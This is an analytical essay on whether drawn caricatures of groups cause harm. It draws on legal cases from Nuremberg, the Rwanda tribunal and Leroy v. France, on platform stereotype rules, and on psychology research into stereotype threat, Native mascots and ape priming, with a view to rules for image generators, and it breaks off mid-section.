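Much of the case for content rules that cover cartoons comes from history. Publishers printed hateful drawings of Jews, Black Americans and Tutsi for readers who knew they were not photographs. This makes the drawings useful for judging whether a picture can degrade a group, or mobilise people who already dislike it, without looking photographic. It is hard to tell from them how much harm a picture does, because the people they showed also faced discriminatory laws, hostile articles and armed men.

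### How a caricature works

A caricaturist picks out whatever makes a face unusual, such as a long chin, and exaggerates it. To find out whether this makes a face easier to recognise, Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, used a computer program that worked from a 37-line tracing of a photograph. The program compared the tracing with an average face of the same sex. If *x* is the position of a point in the tracing, *n* its position in the average face and *k* the degree of exaggeration, the program moved the point to

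$$c = x + k(x - n)$$

With a *k* of 0.5, a nose 10% longer than average becomes 15% longer than average. A negative *k* makes the face more ordinary, and the researchers called the result an anticaricature.

Twenty graduate students then tried to name people from their own department. Correct answers took 3.2 seconds for a caricature, 6.4 seconds for an accurate tracing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature. But the students weren't more accurate with caricatures. They named 33% of the faces from caricatures and 38% from accurate tracings, a difference small enough to be chance.

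The tracings had no shading or hair colour, so they were already hard to recognise. Earlier studies found no advantage for caricatures over photographs, probably because photographs contain much more information. Familiarity with the faces also seems to matter. People who didn't know the faces compared the drawings with photographs and rated the accurate tracings as better likenesses than even mild caricatures.

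Later tests gave mixed results. *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures* found that people recognised caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted pictures, though the effect varied between faces and conditions. *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification* found that caricatured photographs of famous people were no better likenesses than the originals. Rhodes (1998), in *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, concluded that caricatures are effective because they are distinctive.

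Caricatures can be photorealistic. In *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures*, Benson and Perrett (1991) distorted photographs of seven famous faces by up to 48% while keeping their photographic quality. An image generator can do the same, so a rule about caricature would cover different pictures from a rule about drawings.

Unlike a caricature of a person, a caricature of a group gives everyone the same exaggerated feature, which makes them easier to recognise as members of the group and harder to tell apart. The cartoonist then ties the feature to a trait such as greed, for example by drawing a hooked nose above a bag of money. Viewers who have seen enough of these pictures associate the nose with greed even without the bag. None of these experiments tested that last step, since they measured how people recognise individuals, not what they think of a group.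 But the results on familiarity suggest that a group caricature may work best on people who have already learned the association.

### Der Stürmer and the Nuremberg judgment

Julius Streicher, an early member of the Nazi Party, founded the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* in 1923, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Julius Streicher*. Its main cartoonist, Philipp Rupprecht, signed his work "Fips". He drew Jewish men with the same hooked nose, thick lips and bulging eyes year after year, and sometimes put the face on a spider or a snake. Public display cases let people see the paper without buying it.

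No reader could have mistaken a spider with a man's face for a photograph. The drawing portrayed Jews as dangerous and less than human, and readers could grasp that message faster than they could from an article. But the newspaper also used genuine photographs of Jewish people to promote the same stereotype, through its choice of unflattering pictures and the captions its editors wrote.

After the war, the Allies' tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Streicher of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death. The judgment, reproduced in PHDN's *Crimes against Peace*, says he "infected the German mind with the virus of anti-Semitism" through his speeches and articles, and that the paper's circulation reached 600,000 in 1935. The judges cited a 1938 leading article that called the Jew a parasite who must be destroyed, and 26 articles from 1941 to 1944 that demanded extermination, but they did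 not discuss Rupprecht's cartoons.

Besides publishing, Streicher ran the boycott of Jewish businesses in April 1933, called for the Nuremberg Decrees that stripped Jews of citizenship, and was responsible for the demolition of the Nuremberg synagogue in August 1938. The tribunal found no proof that he had joined in planning aggressive war. Its central finding, quoted in Famous Trials' *Excerpts from Julius Streicher's final statement prior to sentencing*, was that he had incited murder and extermination while knowing that Jews in the East were being killed.

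The case is therefore strong evidence that a publisher can commit a grave crime without deceiving anyone about whether a picture is real, but much weaker evidence about the cartoons themselves. When the judges wrote of infecting the German mind, they were describing the effect of all his propaganda together, which they did not try to measure. Measuring it would have been hard, because the government that tolerated the cartoons also silenced the people who would have answered them.

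### Black Americans as stock characters

Around 1830 the white performer Thomas D. Rice became famous in the United States for a song-and-dance act in blackface as a character called Jim Crow. In the minstrel shows that followed, white performers in burnt cork played Black people as lazy, foolish and cheerful. The laws that segregated the South later became known as Jim Crow laws, after Rice's character.

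Printers and manufacturers turned the stage characters into pictures. In the late nineteenth century the lithograph firm Currier & Ives sold a popular "Darktown" series that showed Black firemen and sportsmen bungling whatever they tried. Similar figures appeared on sheet music, postcards, kitchenware and food packaging. The pancake brand Aunt Jemima, launched in 1889, took its name from a minstrel song. Its owner, Quaker Oats, announced in 2020 that it would retire the name because the brand originated in a racial stereotype.

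These goods show that a picture can degrade people without looking hostile. Cartoons in *Der Stürmer* showed Jews as a threat, whereas Aunt Jemima smiled at the customer, and many buyers probably felt affection for her. But she was shown as a servant, and a family that saw her at breakfast every day would hardly have thought of the picture as propaganda.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and campaigned against it, wrote in 1849 that white artists could hardly portray Black people "without most grossly exaggerating their distinctive features". He sat for some 160 photographs, partly because he thought the camera could correct the caricatures. If he was right, a photographic look can make the portrayal of a group less degrading, and *D*, the extra harm from the photographic version of a picture, was negative for portraits like his.

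Photography was not a reliable remedy for degrading caricature, however. In 1897 a studio in Knoxville, Tennessee, photographed a row of naked Black infants and sold the picture with the caption "Alligator Bait". Other companies sold the same joke as a drawing. Most of the degradation came from the idea and the caption, which worked with both photographs and drawings.

The effect of these pictures is even harder to separate from the rest of the system than the effect of *Der Stürmer*. Southern states took the vote from Black citizens with poll taxes, literacy tests and intimidation, and mobs lynched thousands of people. Slavery in North America was about two centuries old when Rice first performed. Minstrel shows were also very popular in Northern cities, where slavery had ended, so the same caricatures existed alongside quite different laws.

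But Northern states discriminated too, and portraying Black people as incapable makes it easier to defend a law that stops them from voting. Most plausibly, the caricatures helped white people feel comfortable with a system that had other causes. This is an argument about how people justified the system, and historians can't test it by seeing what would have happened in the nineteenth century without the pictures.

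### Kangura in two judgments

The Rwandan newspaper *Kangura*, founded by Hassan Ngeze in 1990, presented the Tutsi minority as the enemy of the Hutu majority. After the 1994 genocide, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda tried Ngeze with two founders of the radio station RTLM. The trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze* (2003), examines the newspaper's pictures in much more detail than the Nuremberg judges examined Streicher's.

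The most important picture was on the cover of issue 26, from November 1991. The cover had a drawing of a machete next to the question of what weapons "we" should use to conquer the *Inyenzi* (cockroaches) once and for all, and it joined that word to "Tutsi". A picture of a former president was in the middle, with a call to relaunch the Hutu revolution of 1959.

Ngeze testified that the cover offered a choice between weapons and democracy, with the former president standing for democracy. The judges rejected this, partly because people don't normally "conquer" an enemy by voting. They found that the machete was the answer to the cover's question. Readers needed the text to see the machete as a weapon rather than a farm tool, but the answer itself appeared only in the drawing. This let Ngeze offer an innocent interpretation, which would have been much harder if he had printed the word "machetes".

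The cover also carried photographs of soldiers and modern weapons, which the defence said were part of the supposed choice. The judges disagreed because an unrelated headline separated the photographs from the machete and the question about weapons. The realistic photographs therefore added little or nothing to the threat, which centred on a simple drawing.

François-Xavier Nsanzuwera, a former prosecutor of Kigali, testified that people had handed out the cover for free in the Bugesera region shortly before the massacres of March 1992, and that far fewer people would have died without it. The trial judges found little evidence about the distribution or any link to the killings.

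*Kangura*'s ordinary cartoons troubled the judges less. Several showed Prime Minister Agathe Uwilingiyimana naked, sometimes in bed with another opposition politician. A journalist who had helped create the paper's cartoons testified that they were meant to make people lose respect for the opposition leaders. Others showed Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, in the arms of women or at their breasts. An expert witness explained that these and other cartoons portrayed Tutsi women as spies.

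The judges noted that the cartoons targeted public figures and sexualised the political message, that readers don't necessarily expect cartoons to be accurate, and that political cartoons are often editorial comment. Their reasoning makes sense for the claim that two politicians were secretly working together, but it is less convincing for the Dallaire cartoons, which mocked a powerful man by using a stereotype about women who had no power.

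One witness thought that *Kangura* had played a role in Uwilingiyimana's assassination in April 1994, but accepted that the Presidential Guard had carried it out. Soldiers acting on orders would hardly have needed a cartoon to identify their target. The drawings may have made the murder easier for other people to accept, but the judgment contains no evidence to settle this.

The appeal judgment, *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* (2007), left much less of the case against the paper standing.

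| Material in *Kangura* | Trial judgment, 2003 | Appeal judgment, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover of issue 26, with the machete | A call to destroy the Tutsi | No basis for a conviction, because it appeared before 1994 |
| Cartoons of Uwilingiyimana and Dallaire | Commentary on public figures that sexualised a political message | Not among the grounds for the surviving conviction |
| The paper's contribution to the killings | Helped to cause them | Not proved for the issues of 1994 |
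| Three articles from January and February 1994 | Threatening towards the Tutsi | Direct and public incitement to commit genocide |

The tribunal could convict people only for acts committed in 1994, so the appeal judges never decided that the machete cover was harmless. But some of the cartoons appeared in early 1994, so the time limit doesn't explain why they are missing from the surviving conviction. The appeal judges reviewed four articles from that period and found that three incited genocide. One of them predicted that all Tutsi and "cowardly Hutus" would be exterminated after the UN troops left.

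According to the tribunal's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, but hate speech that doesn't directly call for genocide isn't incitement. The conviction for incitement therefore didn't depend on proof that *Kangura* had caused any killings. Ngeze also remained guilty of aiding and abetting genocide, but for helping to run roadblocks where militiamen picked out Tutsi. The appeal judges replaced his life sentence with 35 years, according to the International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*.

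The appeal judges thought there was "probably a link" between *Kangura* and the genocide because the paper had contributed to the violent climate. But they did not think the evidence proved beyond reasonable doubt that its 1994 issues had contributed substantially to the genocide. They reached a different conclusion about some of RTLM's later broadcasts. In one case, the station announced the number plate of a car that supposedly carried rebels, and killers at a roadblock then murdered a man travelling in it, along with three of his relatives. A broadcast that identifies a car can be linked to a particular killing, which is rarely possible for a cartoon of an ethnic group.

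A criminal court needs evidence linking a person's actions to a death before it can punish them for causing it. A company can set rules for its image generator on weaker evidence, but it shouldn't treat the failure to prove an effect as a sign of a large hidden one.

In all three histories, cartoons were instruments of persecution, and the people who published them evidently thought them useful. But the cartoons appeared together with articles, laws and organised violence, so we can't tell from these histories how much less harm there would have been without them. Researchers who measure the effects of propaganda need a place or a group that it didn't reach for comparison. These cases also don't show that cartoons did more damage than photographs would have done, because they don't include the same insult in both styles.

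### The Muhammad cartoons and the falling towers

In September 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published twelve cartoons under the title "The Face of Muhammad". The best known shows a bearded man with a bomb in his turban. Protests spread to Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and 50 people were killed in them, according to a news story reposted in Islam in Europe's *France* (2008).

Those deaths are unusual evidence of the harm that cartoons can do, because they occurred in protests against the cartoons rather than in attacks by readers who had learned from them to hate Muslims. The anger also took months to build. A group of Danish imams toured the Middle East with a dossier of the cartoons and other images, including a news photograph of a man in a pig mask at a French pig-squealing contest, which had nothing to do with Muhammad. The cartoons caused outrage without looking photographic,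 but the misleading photograph helped to make it worse.

Denmark's Director of Public Prosecutions decided in March 2006 not to bring charges over a newspaper's cartoons of Muhammad. Danish law prohibited public statements that threatened or degraded people because of their religion, and he concluded that the cartoons were about Muhammad and not about Muslims in general. But he wrote that the newspaper had been wrong to suggest that believers must put up with scorn and mockery.

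French judges made a similar distinction after the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* reprinted the cartoons in February 2006. A Paris court acquitted the magazine's editor in 2007. It thought that the turban bomb drawing could, by itself, insult all Muslims, but that its context in an issue about fundamentalism showed no intention to do so. In 2008 an appeal court rejected a Muslim group's claim that the cartoons incited hatred of Islam. Whether a drawing was lawful could therefore depend on its context, even if its style stayed the same.

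On the day of the 11 September 2001 attacks, the French cartoonist Denis Leroy drew four tall buildings collapsing after two aircraft had hit them. His caption parodied an advertising slogan: "We all dreamed of it ... Hamas did it." A weekly in the French Basque Country published the cartoon two days later. A French court fined Leroy €1,500 for complicity in condoning terrorism, and he complained that this violated his freedom of expression.

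In *Affaire Leroy c. France* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that fining Leroy for his cartoon was compatible with the right to free expression, although people sometimes list the case among those that protect cartoons. The court did find the French proceedings unfair, because Leroy had not received one of the judges' reports before the hearing.

France had tried to keep the free-speech complaint out of court by relying on the article that stops people from using human rights to destroy the rights of others. According to ECHR Blog's *Judgment on Apology of Terrorism* (2008), that article had mostly come up in Holocaust denial cases. The court refused to apply it because it found that Leroy's underlying message, the destruction of American imperialism, was not comparable to racism, antisemitism or Islamophobia. It also accepted that satire exaggerates and provokes by nature,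 and that judges should look closely at any interference with it.

Leroy still lost, mainly because of his caption. The court thought that the collapsing buildings alone might have conveyed the political criticism he said he intended, but that with the caption the picture expressed solidarity with the attackers and approval of violence against thousands of civilians. The court also considered that the cartoon appeared two days after the attacks, in a region with its own history of terrorism. The small fine counted in France's favour.

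The court's reasoning is weakest on the cartoon's effect. The court said readers' reactions showed that the cartoon could stir up violence and plausibly affect public order. But the letters and emails the paper published are better evidence that people were upset than that anyone was about to attack someone. The French offence doesn't require an effect, so the court didn't need proof of one, but a company can learn little from this judgment about whether such a picture does real-world harm.

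Leroy also pointed out that a satirical television show had parodied the same slogan in much the same way about three weeks after the attacks, without being prosecuted. The court found no discrimination. The comparison shows that a joke's content alone may do little to determine whether it is prosecuted. It doesn't prove that the authorities were inconsistent, because the two jokes differed in timing and audience.

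### Mockery of belief and degradation of a people

One way to distinguish these cases is by what the picture attacks. People can argue about a religion, a government or an economic system and change their minds about it. Changing one's mind is no answer to Rupprecht's drawings, because they present being Jewish as the offence itself. On this view, even cruel cartoons can legitimately target Muhammad or American power, but no cartoon can legitimately target an ethnic group. The distinction allows ridicule of religious beliefs but still protects believers as people.

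It also guards against rulers who would use a ban on insulting pictures to punish cartoons of themselves. During the *Kangura* trial, a Rwandan journalist said that a colleague from another newspaper had received a four-year sentence for a cartoon of President Habyarimana. Opponents of hatred also need caricature. In 1992 a Rwandan opposition paper published a cartoon of a man who looked like Ngeze on a doctor's couch, complaining that his illness was "Tutsis, Tutsis, Tutsis".

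The other answer is that a belief and the people who hold it are often hard to separate in practice. In a country where most Muslims belong to an immigrant minority, many viewers will take a drawing of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban as a statement about their Muslim neighbours. The cartoonist may have meant only terrorists who invoke Islam, but the drawing doesn't contain that qualification. Muslims may also experience contempt for Muhammad as contempt for themselves, and they can't easily set their faith aside just because a court calls it an idea. People who give this answer tend to consider who holds power over whom, as well as the picture's official subject.

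Both answers have problems. The first can excuse attacks on a minority made under cover of a religious symbol. The second can make a belief immune from ridicule if enough of its followers are offended, and it gives angry crowds some power over what others may draw. The target test seems the better starting point, but anyone applying it has to consider what the joke depends on as well as who appears in the picture. The image of the Obamas as primates, posted on President Trump's account, shows two public figures, yet it works only through an old insult to all Black people. A cartoon of a president as a donkey, drawn to mock a foolish decision, would not normally depend on such an insult.

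### Platform rules on drawn stereotypes

Facebook prohibits particular stereotypes by name. In August 2020 it announced a ban on content depicting blackface and on stereotypes about Jewish people controlling the world. The ban covers both photographs and drawings because it applies to the stereotype, whatever the style of the picture. Moderators also don't have to judge the harm of each post, because the company has already decided that the history of these images is reason enough to remove them.

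The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, considered the blackface rule in April 2021. A Dutch user had posted a video of a child meeting two adults dressed as Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, a traditional holiday character played in blackface. The post apparently had no hateful purpose. Most members of the board supported removing it because a build-up of such images would help create a degrading environment for Black people. A minority saw too little evidence linking this particular video to that harm.

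Meta, Facebook's parent company, considerably loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, including those on immigration and gender. But its list of prohibited stereotypes still included blackface and the claim that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions.

A list like this works best for images with a long and well-known history. It would catch a generated picture in the style of a minstrel poster, whether it looked painted or photographed. Because it would miss a new caricature of a group that isn't on the list, a company also needs a general rule against dehumanising pictures and moderators who can recognise new ones.

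## What research on stereotypes shows about drawn and photographed images

Psychologists can show a stereotyped picture to some people but not others and compare the two groups, which nobody could do with *Der Stürmer* or *Kangura*. These studies concern two different claims, though people who want rules against demeaning pictures often cite them for a single claim, that such pictures do psychological damage. The first is that a stereotype impairs the people it describes. The best-known version is stereotype threat, a proposed drop in performance when people fear confirming a negative stereotype of their group. The second is that seeing stereotyped images, known as stereotype exposure, changes how viewers judge the group shown.

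A stereotyped image could make viewers more prejudiced without harming the performance of the group it depicts, or the reverse. A cartoon of lazy immigrants, for example, might make an employer less willing to hire immigrants but have no effect on their exam results. The distinction matters because the evidence for stereotype threat, the effect on performance, has become much weaker. A rule on cartoons that relied on stereotype threat would lose its justification, even if cartoons do make employers more prejudiced.

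### Stereotype threat after the replications

Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced stereotype threat in 1995. They gave Black and white students at Stanford University difficult verbal questions from a graduate school admissions test. When they presented the questions as a measure of intellectual ability, the Black students did worse than white students with similar earlier scores. When they presented the same questions as a problem-solving exercise, the gap largely disappeared. In their fourth experiment, asking students to state their race before the test was enough to lower the Black students' scores.

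In *Consuming Images* (2002), Paul Davies, Steven Spencer and colleagues brought images into this research by showing people television commercials that portrayed women in stereotyped ways. Women who had watched these commercials did worse on a maths test, but men did not. In two further experiments, the commercials led women to choose verbal questions over maths questions and made them less interested in careers that involve numbers. Television commercials mostly show filmed actors, so even if these results are solid, we can learn little from them about cartoons.

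Many studies of stereotype threat were small, and small studies are misleading if researchers mainly publish the ones that find an effect. With 20 women in each of two groups, the difference in scores must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant drops, the average published drop will be larger than that even if the true effect is zero.

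Paulette Flore's dissertation, *Stereotype threat and differential item functioning*, pooled the existing studies of schoolchildren. It found that stereotype threat had a small negative effect on maths performance, but also found signs that selective publishing had distorted the results. Booth (2025), in *An investigation of stereotype threat as an insight into the replication crisis*, examined papers from 2001 to 2023 on women's maths performance. Over that period, samples grew and more researchers shared their data, but most other aspects of quality did not improve significantly.

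One way to avoid selective publishing is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) used this format for *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, a study of 2,064 pupils in Dutch high schools. They found no overall effect of stereotype threat on the girls' scores, and none among the girls who should be most vulnerable according to the theory, such as those who were anxious about maths. If about half the pupils were girls, the study should have been able to detect an average drop of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be three points on an IQ test.

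FORRT's *Stereotype Threat*, a textbook chapter, points out that Dutch children may not believe that girls are worse at maths, and so had no stereotype to fear. A study in a single country can't rule that out. For *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues (2026) therefore organised eight direct replications of a well-known 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens, with 1,502 participants in total. Stereotype threat theory predicts that a threatening description of the test will lower women's scores more than men's. A commentary, *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, calls the project the most rigorous test so far of a classic effect on women's maths performance, and notes that the predicted pattern did not appear.

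Results from real exams also give little support for stereotype threat. Lawrence Stricker and William Ward asked some candidates about their ethnicity or gender before a real test and did not ask others. *Hidden Figures* (Replication Index, 2017) reports that neither question had a significant effect on scores, even though the samples were large and the manipulation was very close to Steele and Aronson's fourth experiment. In PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*, Shewach, who worked on the meta-analysis, said that the effect on adults in high-stakes tests "may range from negligible to small". Blatant manipulations had stronger effects, but candidates rarely encounter them before a real exam.

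Murphy offers a reasonable defence of stereotype threat in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, arguing that stereotypes about women and maths have weakened, so the effect on women has become harder to find. Murphy cites a registered meta-analysis which suggests that stereotypes about Black people's intellectual abilities have not declined in the same way. The failed replications with women don't refute Steele and Aronson's original claim about race. But changing attitudes can't explain Stricker and Ward's results, which date from 1998 and 2004. Defenders could say instead that a real exam already threatens everyone, whether or not it asks about ethnicity. That may be true, but then another reminder of the stereotype makes little difference in real exams, where scores matter most.

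Stereotype threat therefore gives very little support to an argument about cartoons. Anyone who relies on it has to show that the effect exists outside the laboratory, that pictures can trigger it, and that drawn pictures can too. The first claim is in serious doubt, and the research on commercials is early evidence for only the second.

### Mascots and the students they depict

Research on sports mascots is much closer to the question, because some mascots are drawings. Until a few years ago, the Cleveland Indians baseball team used a logo called Chief Wahoo, a grinning cartoon with a red face and a feather. In *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses* (2008), Fryberg, Markus and colleagues tested how such images affect Native American students. They did not measure test performance, so the failed replications of stereotype threat don't directly count against their findings.

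In the first experiment, 48 high school pupils on a reservation in Arizona wrote down the first words that came to mind after seeing Chief Wahoo, Disney's Pocahontas or a short list of statistics on problems such as suicide and dropping out of school. The pupils mostly responded well to the two drawn figures. About 80% of the words they wrote after seeing Chief Wahoo were positive, compared with 8% after the statistics.

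The other three experiments compared students who saw such images with a control group who saw none. Pupils rated their current self-esteem in the second experiment and their community in the third, for example whether its members could act to make things better. In the fourth, undergraduates at a mostly Native university described what they would be like in a year, and the researchers counted the descriptions that concerned school or work. This experiment also used two mascots that were not cartoons: the University of Illinois's Chief Illiniwek, a white man in costume, and a historical image of an American Indian that represents Haskell Indian Nations University.

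The table shows how far each group fell below the control group, in standard deviations.

| What students saw | Self-esteem (71 pupils) | Community worth (150 pupils) | Goals for school or work (179 undergraduates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Wahoo | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Disney's Pocahontas | 1.23 | 0.62 | Not tested |
| List of social problems | 0.76 | 0.44 | Not tested |
| Chief Illiniwek | Not tested | Not tested | 0.56 |
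| Haskell Indian | Not tested | Not tested | 0.60 |

These results suggest that someone can like a picture and still feel worse after seeing it. Fryberg and colleagues attribute this to how rarely Native Americans appear in American media. In a two-week sample of prime-time television from 2002, only 6 of 1,488 characters were Native American. If nearly all the images of a group show warriors and princesses, even flattering ones remind its members how few roles other people can imagine for them. On this theory, the harm depends on what other images of the group people see, and a cartoon of a group often shown in many ordinary roles would do less harm.

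The effect on self-esteem is suspiciously large. A drop of 1.34 standard deviations would mean that one look at a small picture of a famous logo moved an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 9th. With only about 18 pupils in each group, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1 standard deviations. An experiment twice the size found a drop in community worth that was less than half as large.

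Before seeing Chief Wahoo, the pupils in the first three experiments also read that "most people know very little about American Indians" beyond the mascot images in the media. The control group read only that they would fill in questionnaires about themselves and their community. Reading that most people know your group only through mascots might be discouraging even without a picture.

The fourth experiment provides better evidence on this point. The undergraduates did not read that text, but they answered two questions, one about whether the image influenced how Americans think about American Indians and one about whether it influenced how they felt about being American Indian. Another group answered the same questions about an advertisement for the American Indian College Fund, which showed a young Native woman in front of microscopes. Students who saw the advertisement listed about as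 many goals for school and work as the control group, and significantly more than students who saw any of the mascots. The questions alone therefore can't explain the result. However, an advertisement for a college fund might make students think about college, which would widen the gap between them and the mascot groups even if the mascots had no effect.

A smaller experiment found effects on mood. LaRocque and colleagues showed two slide shows to 33 Native and 36 non-Native students at the University of North Dakota, whose teams were then called the Fighting Sioux. One contained images such as the official logo, and the other insulting versions of it. The Native students felt worse after both, while the others felt worse only after the insulting one. The university was in a bitter dispute over the name at the time, so the logo may have reminded Native students of the dispute as much as of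 the stereotype.

All these studies measured people's reactions shortly after they saw the images. In *The psychosocial effects of Native American mascots*, a review of the field, Davis-Delano, Gone and Fryberg (2020) acknowledge that no study had yet connected mascots to the social problems Native Americans face, although they think a connection is plausible. A brief drop in self-esteem is a much smaller harm than one that lasts for years. However, a student at a school with such a mascot sees it every day, and LaRocque and colleagues found that students who had attended the university longer reported more distress about it.

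### Mascots and everyone else

The studies of non-Native viewers test the effects of exposure to stereotypes. A 2010 study by Chu Kim-Prieto and colleagues tested whether a Native American mascot makes people stereotype a different group. At the University of Illinois, 79 students filled in a questionnaire about Asian Americans. It came in a folder with stickers of Chief Illiniwek, one with stickers of the university's letter "I", or a plain one. According to Davis-Delano and colleagues, the students with the Illiniwek folder agreed more with stereotypes of Asian Americans than the others did.

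In the second experiment, 161 students in New Jersey who did not know about the controversy over the Illiniwek mascot read either a complimentary paragraph about him or one about an arts centre. Those who read about the mascot again agreed more with the stereotypes. This makes it less likely that the first result came from the dispute on the Illinois campus. But the second experiment used no picture, which suggests that the idea of the mascot was enough to produce the effect. If so, a rule about how the mascot looks would not address the cause. Both experiments are also too small to show much about the size of the effect, as the first had only about 26 people per folder.

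Several other experiments used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair certain words with certain faces. In *Activating Stereotypes with Brand Imagery* (2017), Angle, Dagogo-Jack and colleagues showed 81 students either an unfamiliar Native American logo or a kangaroo. Politically liberal students who saw the Native logo were quicker to link Native Americans with words such as "savage", but conservative students weren't. The logo didn't change students' answers when the researchers asked them openly whether American Indians were warlike. In a later experiment with 399 students near four cities, liberal students near Cleveland, whose baseball team used the Chief Wahoo logo, made the warlike association more strongly than those near Detroit, whose team is the Tigers. Students near Atlanta, whose team has a tomahawk logo, were no different from those near Miami.

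Melissa Burkley and colleagues showed 132 students Native American logos, logos of white people, or neutral pictures, then had them read an ambiguous diary entry. The Native American logos made a supposedly Native American author seem more aggressive, but only to students who were already prejudiced against Native Americans. A master's thesis by Cross similarly found that people with strongly authoritarian views stereotyped more after seeing Native American logos.

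Davis-Delano and colleagues treat these findings as consistent, but they are not easy to reconcile. In one study the logo affected liberals and not conservatives, while in the others it affected people who were prejudiced or authoritarian. The studies used different measures, so all the findings could be correct. But we'd also expect this pattern if the average effect were close to zero and researchers looked for a subgroup in which an effect appeared.

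The review's most impressive claim is that every study it covers found something undesirable. *Twenty Years of Research into the Health Impacts of Native-themed Mascots*, another review, reached a mostly negative verdict in 2022 as well. Such agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Davis-Delano and colleagues count nine experimental projects, most with small samples. Suppose the effect is real and each project had a 60% chance of detecting it, which is probably generous. The chance that all nine would succeed is then

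$$0.6^9 \approx 1\%$$

Some unsuccessful experiments or analyses have therefore probably gone unreported. Fryberg is also an author of both the review and the experiments it describes as the strongest evidence. The true effects are probably smaller than the published ones, but this doesn't show that mascots are harmless. The review found no evidence that they benefit Native Americans, although their supporters usually claim that they do.

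### Ape imagery and judgements of police violence

People who object to pictures like the one of the Obamas as primates often cite *Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008), which linked the comparison between Black people and apes to support for police violence. Of the paper's six studies, the ones with drawings measured perception and attention, and the one on police violence used words.

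In the first study, a computer flashed photographs of Black or white men at 121 male Stanford students for 30 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. The students then watched blurred line drawings of animals, including apes, gradually become clearer. Those who had seen Black faces recognised the apes after 20.2 frames on average, compared with 26.2 for those who had seen white faces and 22.8 for those who had seen none. Each frame lasted half a second, so the first group was about three seconds faster than the second. White and non-white students showed the same pattern, regardless of their scores on a prejudice questionnaire.

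The next two studies reversed the order. The researchers flashed drawings of apes and then showed two faces side by side, followed by a dot where one of the faces had been. After the apes, students spotted the dot faster if it replaced a Black face, which suggests that they had been looking there. But each student did this only once. The studies had 58 and 49 students, each study split into four groups, so each group's average came from roughly a dozen key presses.

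In the study on police violence, 115 white male students first saw either words for apes, such as "gorilla", or words for big cats, again too briefly to notice. They then watched a two-minute video of police officers beating a suspect. A mug shot at the beginning led some of them to believe the suspect was Black and others that he was white. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how justified the beating was.

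| Hidden words | Black suspect | White suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apes | 3.88 | 2.86 |
| Big cats | 2.90 | 3.13 |

Big cats were a good comparison for apes because other students had rated them as more violent and more African than apes, so neither association can easily explain the result. The ape words raised the rating for the Black suspect by 0.98 points, but this estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8.

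The larger problem is the method, priming, in which a brief or subtle cue is supposed to influence a later judgement. In a 1979 experiment, Srull and Wyer found that people who had worked with hostile sentences judged someone else's behaviour as more hostile. When many laboratories repeated it for the *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018), one measure moved by less than a tenth of a point in the predicted direction and the other by about as much in the opposite direction. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes a similar failure for the claim that words about old age make people walk more slowly, and says that researchers have largely abandoned this kind of work. Neither project repeated the study on police violence, but Goff and colleagues used small samples and even subtler cues than Srull and Wyer, so their result needs a large replication before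 anyone bases a policy on it.

The researchers also looked for the association between Black people and apes outside the laboratory. They studied newspaper coverage of 153 murder cases in Philadelphia where the defendant could face execution. Articles about Black defendants contained an average of 8.5 words that readers associated with apes, such as "brute" or "prowl", compared with 2.2 for white defendants. Coverage of Black defendants who were sentenced to death contained more of these words than coverage of those who were not, even after the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime. But the sample included only 15 white defendants, and reporters may have used harsher language about the same crimes that horrified jurors.

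*The essence of innocence* (2014), a later paper by Goff and other colleagues, found that participants generally saw Black boys as older and less innocent than white boys of the same age. This was not limited to participants who associated Black people with apes, but the strength of that association predicted racial disparities in police violence towards children. This finding is more relevant to real harm than a rating of a video. But it is a correlation, and doesn't show whether pictures create or strengthen either the association or the violence.

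The research gives some support to the idea that an old caricature can survive as a mental association. In one study of 65 white students, only 9% said they had heard of the stereotype that Black people are like apes, yet as a group they were quicker to pair Black names with apes than with big cats. The research doesn't show that seeing a cartoon that depicts a Black politician as an ape makes anyone more willing to excuse violence.

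### Pictures against words

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence on stereotype exposure. The study compared the top Google image results for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", with how those categories appear in news text. The images were more strongly gendered than the text. They also showed a larger share of men across occupations than the US census did.

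The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment to test whether this affects people. Of the 450 Americans they recruited, 423 completed it. Participants googled 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture or a written description of each, while a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. After each search, participants said which gender they associated with the occupation. The researchers scored the strength of that association from 0 (none) to 1 (exclusively male or female).

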